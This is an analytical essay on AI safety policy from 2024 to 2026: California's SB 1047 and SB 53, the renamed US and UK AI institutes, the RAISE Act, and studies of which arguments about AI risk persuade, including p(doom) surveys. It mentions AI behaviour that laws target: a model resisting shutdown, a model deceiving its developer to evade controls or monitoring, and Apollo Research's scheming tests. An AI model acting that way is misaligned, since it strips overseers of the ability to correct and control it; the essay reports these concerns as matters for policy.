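SB 1047 used the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order but would have required much more of developers. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and it would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident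 to the state's attorney general.

A violation that hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

The theoretical argument influenced several of the duties, although the definition of critical harm doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. The shutdown requirement matters most if a system might resist being switched off. Developers also had to consider whether someone could use their model to create another one that would cause critical harm, a cautious legal version of I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested,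 if this increased the risk of critical harm.

Wiener had therefore already described the danger in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and sums of money, but some opponents still called it science fiction. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, complained to the Financial Times in June 2024 that the bill created massive liabilities for "science-fiction risks". That description fits some parts of the bill better than others. Criminals were already launching cyberattacks on hospitals and pipelines, but no AI model had caused half a billion dollars of damage by committing a crime on its own initiative.

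In its statement on the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business lobby, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said that this bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the industry's global hub. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill. Wiener defended it by arguing that people tend to wait for a technology to do harm before they act.

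### Did Newsom veto it as speculation?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve."

His main objections concerned the bill's design. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of where people used it or whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

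The second objection makes good sense for a risk such as bias in hiring, which depends on what an employer uses the model for. It is much weaker for weapons, because someone planning an attack could get help from a general-purpose chatbot that its developer had released for answering emails.

Newsom came closest to calling the bill speculative when he wrote that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He objected that the bill lacked evidence, which left Wiener room to come back with more. Newsom had also opened his message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. On the day of the veto he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the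 state find another approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Newsom is a Democrat and issued the veto five weeks before the presidential election, so the change of administration in Washington can't explain it.

### "AI opportunity" in Paris

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice-President J. D. Vance addressed the Paris summit, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He told delegates he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

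Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI now would unfairly help the leading companies. Both claims are about the harms of regulation, so a listener could accept them and still believe that people might lose control of AI.

Vance was much less relaxed about foreign governments. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records him accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, and promising to "block such efforts full stop". People could still talk to this administration about the dangers of AI if those dangers came from an adversary.

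Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. Britain did not sign either. Its Labour government thought the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits that had focused on safety.

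### Britain changes one word

On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described an institute concerned with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

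These assurances are only partly true. As eWeek points out, the institute's stated aim when the government launched it in 2023 was to explore all the risks, including social harms. Dropping bias therefore did narrow its remit, though Kyle said his department would handle it elsewhere.

Loss of control remained a concern. In a letter explaining the change to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the first international report led by Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of such risks and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". His view was broader than that of Computing, which expected the institute to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime.

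Kyle described the possibility as a matter for scientists to investigate and did not mention extinction. He put it in the last substantive paragraph of a letter mainly about weapons and crime. But he was still making the argument from theory, in official language, ten days after the government had supposedly moved on. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to include almost anything.

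### America changes more

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been imposed "under the guise of national security", but it still gave the centre a job defined largely by national security. The centre would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

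That list does not include loss of control. The closest item is "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. Testers might look for hidden behaviour in much the same way whether a foreign government had planted it or a model had picked it up in training, but the department assigned them only the first case.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This was also a tactful response, since the administration might have closed the institute.

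Both were partly right, because the purpose changed while much of the testing continued. In May 2026 NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST also gave a reason for testing unrelated to safety, which was that the government needed to understand the state of international competition in AI.

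### David Sacks and the "doomers"

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, attacked safety advocates repeatedly in 2025. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in an August post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said the doomers had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that competition was spreading power around.

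This is a better argument than calling the warnings science fiction, because it tests a prediction against facts that anyone can check. It counts against anyone who expected a single company to be far ahead by 2025. But Sacks also wrote that models still needed heavy prompting and human verification, and that models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives. Such models could not have started an intelligence explosion, so the absence of one was weak evidence of what more capable models would do. The case for AI risk also doesn't depend on one company winning, since several competing companies could each build a system they can't control. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

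By October he was arguing about motives. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he responded to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. In his November attack on Open Philanthropy, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture, who estimated that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI.

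Roytburg also quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism. Adelstein objected that most people who fear AI are worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and that the billionaires were not paying for campaigns about those issues.

### The same senator tries again

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025. Wiener also wrote a second bill, SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

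| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Human harm | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
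| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Developer discloses how far outsiders were involved |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and what they do when a model reaches one, though the state doesn't prescribe any test or pass mark. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters if companies don't release their most capable models.

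SB 53 imposed lighter duties than SB 1047 but addressed loss of control more explicitly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause harm on the scale in the table. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user". SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no clause about evading control. The legislature also named loss of control in SB 53's findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks.

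SB 53 even covers scheming. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers don't have to report deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it. That exception addresses the complaint that laboratory demonstrations reveal little about ordinary use, and it spares researchers from reporting every successful experiment.

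The law's threshold of 50 casualties is far below Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and a single bad train crash can cause as many. But an event that killed everyone would also pass that threshold, so the law covers extinction too. Legislators who worry only about terrorists can therefore vote for the same text as those who worry about superintelligence.

### New York and the European Union

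New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, close to her deadline. She first proposed replacing the whole text with California's weaker wording, but legislators got some of their stricter measures restored through negotiation, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). California's legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats that sentence with "and" in place of "but".

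Hochul's stated objection, like Newsom's, concerned drafting. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers must publish frameworks that cover their thresholds for catastrophic risk, as in California. New York is stricter about incidents, requiring developers to report them within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. It is also creating an office in its financial regulator to administer the law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the negotiations reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a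 client alert from the law firm Wiley.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more testing than either state does. Companies that sign agree to evaluate their most capable models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They also agree to use outside evaluators in most cases and to send the results to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act that the code is based on is binding. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

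### Was it the framing, the lobbying or China?

Security language lasted better than talk of extinction. Officials in London and Washington kept testing AI for cyberattack and biological weapons risks under the new names, and none of the laws depends on a claim that AI could end humanity. But the worry about losing control of AI outlasted the word "existential". That worry appears in Kyle's letter, the Californian statute and the European code, and is missing mainly from Lutnick's instructions to CAISI.

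SB 1047's many measurable duties disappeared, which makes it harder to argue that measurable duties survived. The bill required developers to have a working shutdown procedure, an auditor's report and test records that somebody else could use, all of which an inspector can check. The duty that remained was to publish a framework that the company writes for itself.

How much the bills demanded explains this pattern better than how they framed the risk. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, governor and computing-power threshold, and both described the danger as weapons, cyberattacks and machines acting without supervision. Newsom's two main objections to SB 1047, that it left out small models and ignored where people use large ones, apply equally to SB 53. The legislature acknowledged the gap on small models and suggested that it might need another law later. The biggest change was that the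 state demanded less. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them SB 53 largely made existing practice compulsory.

Newsom's priorities had not changed much either. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeated the figure of 32 companies out of 50 from his veto message. It gave two other reasons for signing. The federal government had failed to act, and the experts had based their report on "an empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do, which answered his complaint about evidence. The evidence may have mattered, but nobody can separate its effect from that of a bill that was cheaper for companies.

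Lobbying does not explain every outcome. The RAISE Act became law despite millions of dollars of lobbying against it, according to *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the bill's sponsor in the New York State Senate, who had good reason to emphasize the opposition. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed it a week after Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. If companies and the White House alone had decided the matter, there would probably have been no law.

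Competition with China gave Vance and Sacks a reason to oppose anything that might slow American companies. It also gave the government a reason to keep a staff of expert testers, because officials wanted to know how good Chinese models were and whether they contained back doors. That helps explain why CAISI survived in an administration that disliked its original name, but not why California's legislators wrote a clause about models that evade their own developers.

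The treatment of bias suggests that governments did not choose which risks to keep solely on the strength of the evidence. In 2018 the House of Lords described biased and opaque decisions that were already happening, so the concern did not depend on a theory about future machines. Yet Kyle took bias out of the British institute's remit, and Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks did not include it. Vance had told the Paris summit that American AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and must not become a tool of censorship, which made work on fairness and misinformation politically suspect in Washington, however well researchers had documented the harm. Both governments kept biological weapons on their lists, even though the case for concern rested partly on developers' inability to rule out the danger.

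## What do surveys and experiments show about which arguments persuade?

California's two bills differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much their wording mattered. An experiment can isolate the effect of wording, because researchers can show different arguments to similar people on the same day and compare their answers. Several teams have tested arguments about AI on the public this way. Some of the most detailed accounts of what persuades officials come from the people who lobby them.

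### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments that they ran between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

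In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

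The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

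After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the two figures in the top row and the 0.18 below them remained statistically significant. The only sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Whatever they had read, participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both long-term risks and present problems. But people answered soon after reading five headlines, so the result can't show what years of coverage do. It also may not apply to legislatures, which have limited time to divide between the two. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

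### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Someone who accepts that AI might be catastrophic may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025.

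Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. After 15 such questions, a typical respondent had seen each message three or four times. The method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which did well whatever their wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six topics.

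The ranking is relative, so a message that came last might still persuade many people who saw it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One sentence about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" scored so low that it pulled the average for mental health down from about zero. Nobody in the study signed a petition or called a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and communications organisations and wanted to build a public movement. They also take extinction seriously, so that theme's poor showing was inconvenient for them. To explain it, they suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have known. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no direct experimental evidence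 shows they apply to AI. One counterexample is the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion on nuclear war. They reply that its audiences had Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War to draw on.

Their proposed strategy is to campaign on jobs and children and hope that the resulting laws will help with catastrophes too. Testing before release, independent audits and liability rules would serve both purposes. They concede that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots. The jobs theme may also be weaker than its score suggests, because focus group participants rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

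### An evening at Harvard

One sentence is too short to include the premises of the argument from theory. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented a much longer version to an audience at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

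Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About 180 people attended. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The rise in the median, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

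People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in 2023. Respondents also had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and both had been on stage, so some listeners may have given the answers they thought were wanted. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed with the 22-word extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in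 earlier surveys.

Still, the result is compatible with the message test. The theory can raise the estimates of interested newcomers who spend an hour on it, yet do worse than a sentence about jobs when people have only seconds to choose.

### Why informed people are harder to move

Ten experts are too few to generalise from, but informed people also seldom changed their minds in a much larger exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction, and were offered money for doing so. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

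Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why They Disagree*. They used a group of language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs to find where the reasoning diverged. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about present facts.

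Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, are one such pair. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers one podcast, and human coders checked the models' work for only a sample of thirty speakers, so it describes the debate only roughly.

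If the map is right, a capability evaluation can persuade people only about what a model can do now. It can convince an official that a model finds flaws in software, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept that result and still disagree about extinction.

Some experts may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Field also cites research in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to anything philosophical. That preference fits the success in 2016 of the imaginary cleaning robot, an example from researchers at Google and OpenAI.

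### Briefing members of Parliament

Between late 2024 and May 2025, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, and the others sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is a practitioner's account of what worked, not a controlled study.

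She advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the lawmaker will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she began by handing lawmakers the 22-word statement and the list of signatories. As they read the names, some would remark that even Bill Gates had signed. She explained why the signatories were worried only after that.

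García Martínez handled loss of control in the same way, by quoting the international report and the British government itself. Peter Kyle had told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". If a lawmaker suspected chief executives of exaggerating to attract investment, she pointed to Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had risked millions of dollars in shares by speaking out.

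She explained how developers train AI systems before using Apollo Research's experiments on scheming, and a newspaper article about them, as examples of tests. Without that explanation, some listeners assumed that a machine had to be conscious or evil to scheme. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that these products are safe before anyone uses them.

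Most of the lawmakers knew little about AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A lawmaker assured her that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it.

One in three of the lawmakers publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told García Martínez at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. A signature is better evidence of persuasion than a polite meeting, a distinction she is careful to make. But the lawmakers had agreed to meet her, they gave up little by signing, and nobody tried the other version of the pitch on a similar group. Her account therefore can't show how many would have signed if she had begun with the theory or with a test.

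Another practitioner, who briefs ministers' advisers and senior civil servants in Europe, thinks the choice of framing is secondary because most policymakers he meets have never heard the argument in any form. He guesses that about 2 per cent know enough to have an opinion, roughly 10 per cent have heard something, mostly dismissals like LeCun's, and the other 88 per cent have never discussed it. These are one man's impressions of his own contacts, but they are consistent with García Martínez's experience that unsolicited emails were more productive than she had expected.

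Surveys of people close to government provide only limited evidence about which arguments persuade them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts how they expected countries to govern AI by 2035. Only 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. This result reflects the experts' views of governments' capacity but doesn't show which arguments they found convincing.

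### What do AI researchers answer when asked for a number?

Many advocates try to convey the danger of AI with a single number called p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began partly as a joke among researchers, but these estimates now appear in newspapers and hearings, as Evan Hubinger's did in September 2026.

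Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They did so because some people feared superintelligence within decades while others ignored it as science fiction, and nobody knew how common each view was.

The best-known survey since then is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which collected responses in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Each participant received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broadest version was about future AI advances causing this outcome, another was about them causing it within the next 100 years, and the third was about human inability to control advanced AI causing it.

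For the broadest question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a writer can choose the one that suits the story. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, because the one very high answer raises the mean. Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out how much the answers varied and that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

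The wording of the question made a large difference. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of participants who gave at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent across versions. The version with the highest share therefore had a median of at least 10 per cent, while the median for the broadest question was 5 per cent. The other two questions each describe only part of what the broadest one covers, so their answers should be lower. Large groups of experts who really had a probability in mind would not give a higher answer to a narrower question.

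Other critics worried about who had replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and points out that 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, compared with 4 per cent in a larger survey by Cian O'Donovan and others. Even so, 85 per cent of those contacted did not take part.

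In the survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cites, more than half similarly gave 10 per cent or higher. A legislator may find a question about policy more useful. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that over half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Individual estimates of the probability of doom differ far more than these summaries suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent (LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Yampolskiy), with Hinton between 10 and 20 per cent, Bengio at 20 and Yudkowsky above 95. Doom means extinction to some of them and a permanent loss of power to others.

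Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the broadest of the 2023 survey questions. Longer reasoning barely changed their estimates. The models learned from human-written text, probably including reports of these surveys, so the similarity between their estimates and researchers' is not independent support.

### Can anyone justify such a probability?

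Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. For a restriction to be legitimate, they say, the government must explain it to the people it affects, and if it rests on a probability, someone must be able to explain that probability. They conclude that each method they consider for doing so fails for extinction from AI.

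An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Present data doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but it would describe today's technology, not the systems people fear.

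Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, although none has struck in human history, because they can model how it would happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or politics. Carlsmith's estimate has the form of a model, since he multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but each probability is his own judgement.

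**Personal judgement.** The remaining option is an expert's informed guess. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among the forecasters. A quarter of the specialists said 12 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might come up with, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

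People might reasonably trust a forecaster whose earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability of an event. The second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the error barely worsens the second forecaster's score.

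The logarithmic scoring rule rewards forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, the second forecaster's average score is worse by roughly ε², where ε is the 1 per cent floor. Luck makes an average over N questions vary by an amount proportional to 1/√N, which falls below ε² only when N reaches about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million questions. Under the Brier rule, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the difference is about ε³, and luck's effect falls below that only after about a trillion questions.

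These totals assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. No human forecaster has a record that long, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the guesses are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher guesses. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who wrongly calls an event impossible, so an unsure forecaster has reason to guess high.

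Officials may also interpret probability estimates differently from how forecasters intend them. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15 per cent and described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

### Can officials decide without one?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman disclosed working for the forecasting site Metaculus.

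The strongest reason for this view is that a decision implies an estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a testing programme costs £1 billion and a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion. The programme is worth its price if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by at least one in 10,000. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the reduction were smaller than that. Price's principle, that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability, also requires at least a rough probability to compare with the threshold.

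But this calculation should use the change in probability that the programme would bring about, rather than p(doom), as one reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A minister could rightly refuse to fund tests that would make no difference to a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, yet fund tests that would halve a 1 per cent chance. Surveys of researchers have given far more prominence to the size of the danger than to how much any given law would change it.

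Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, much as the White House did in 2016. They would also accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk.

Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the danger turns out to be large. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but an advocate of restrictions could reply that the companies are imposing a risk on everybody else. Better forecasts would not settle which side should have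 to prove its case.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the numbers themselves. A survey median of 5 per cent is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is not a reliable estimate of how likely the danger is.

### Why a worried public may not change policy

Existential risk came last in the message test in October 2025. That same month, a YouGov poll asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. So the extinction message probably failed because people found other subjects more pressing, not because they thought it absurd.

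Political scientists call the importance voters give an issue its salience. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. When an issue's salience is low, legislators can ignore the majority's view without losing many votes, and lobbying has more influence on the outcome.

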